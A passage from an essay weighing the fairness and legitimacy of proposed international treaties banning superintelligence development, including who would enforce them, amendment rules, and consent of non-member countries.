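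A ban would also be easier to undo, because governments can repeal a treaty or dismiss its inspectors but might have no way to remove a ruler with a superintelligence. That advantage would shrink if the enforcer exempted itself from the ban and kept improving its own AI, since other countries would steadily lose the means to resist it.

Countries outside the council have reason to fear this kind of permanent hierarchy. Under Article I of the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports that fear. Its limited first term gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage when it came up for renewal, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals.

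The end of the ban may matter most to these countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that before the restrictions end, governments might set up a single AI development project under global monitoring. The draft does not specify who would own or run it. Since the two council members can amend the treaty alone, they could end the ban when it suited them and build the first superintelligence together. The ban might then have protected their lead while more than 190 other countries obeyed it for decades.

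The treaty could make it easier to tighten the ban than to loosen it. The United States and China could lower the training limits on their own, but they would need the votes of, say, two thirds of all members to raise them or to approve a superintelligence project. The treaty could also guarantee in advance that every member would get a share of the benefits of any such project. Both governments would dislike these terms, but they would give up only the right to build superintelligence without other countries' permission, which a genuine ban would take away anyway.

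### Which enforcer would be most legitimate

An enforcer can be powerful without having a right to rule. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Such a body should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, achieve things that other feasible arrangements could not, and live up to its own stated aims. It should also be open enough for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions.

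The United States acting alone would do worst on consent, since no other country would have agreed to its rules. It might still claim that nobody else could prevent a catastrophe. That claim would be much more convincing if the United States had stopped its own laboratories first, because an enforcer that builds superintelligence while forbidding it to others fails by its own stated aims.

A ban run by the United States and China would have a better claim, because other members would have chosen to join and the two powers would obey the same limits. But the two countries have only a little over a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Countries that joined under threat of losing chips and trade would also have given weaker consent. The best defence of a two-power ban is that it might be the only kind that works, but this would no longer hold if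 a wider body could enforce a ban nearly as well.

The Security Council has the broadest formal consent, because every UN member has accepted the Charter. But most members joined long after the victors of the Second World War had chosen the permanent members, and had no realistic chance to change the veto. India has more people than any other country but no permanent seat. A ban that the Council could enforce against India but not against France would be lawful, but many Indians would reasonably consider it unfair.

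By this standard, a wide treaty coalition has the best claim if it includes both superpowers and gives every member a vote. Its members would all consent to the same rules and live under them, and they could punish a powerful violator without its permission. A coalition of middle powers alone would have a weaker claim, because it would be trying to coerce countries that had no vote in it. MIRI's fifteen-member version of the treaty is a compromise, since it gives the great powers permanent seats but lets the others outvote them.

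A country that stays out has not consented, however the members vote. Enforcers would have to justify their treatment of it by the danger it posed to everyone else, much as a city can stop a householder from storing explosives even if he voted against the rule. That danger would justify inspecting the country's large data centres or refusing to sell it AI chips, but not cutting off its supply of phone chips to force it to join, which the MIRI draft would allow.
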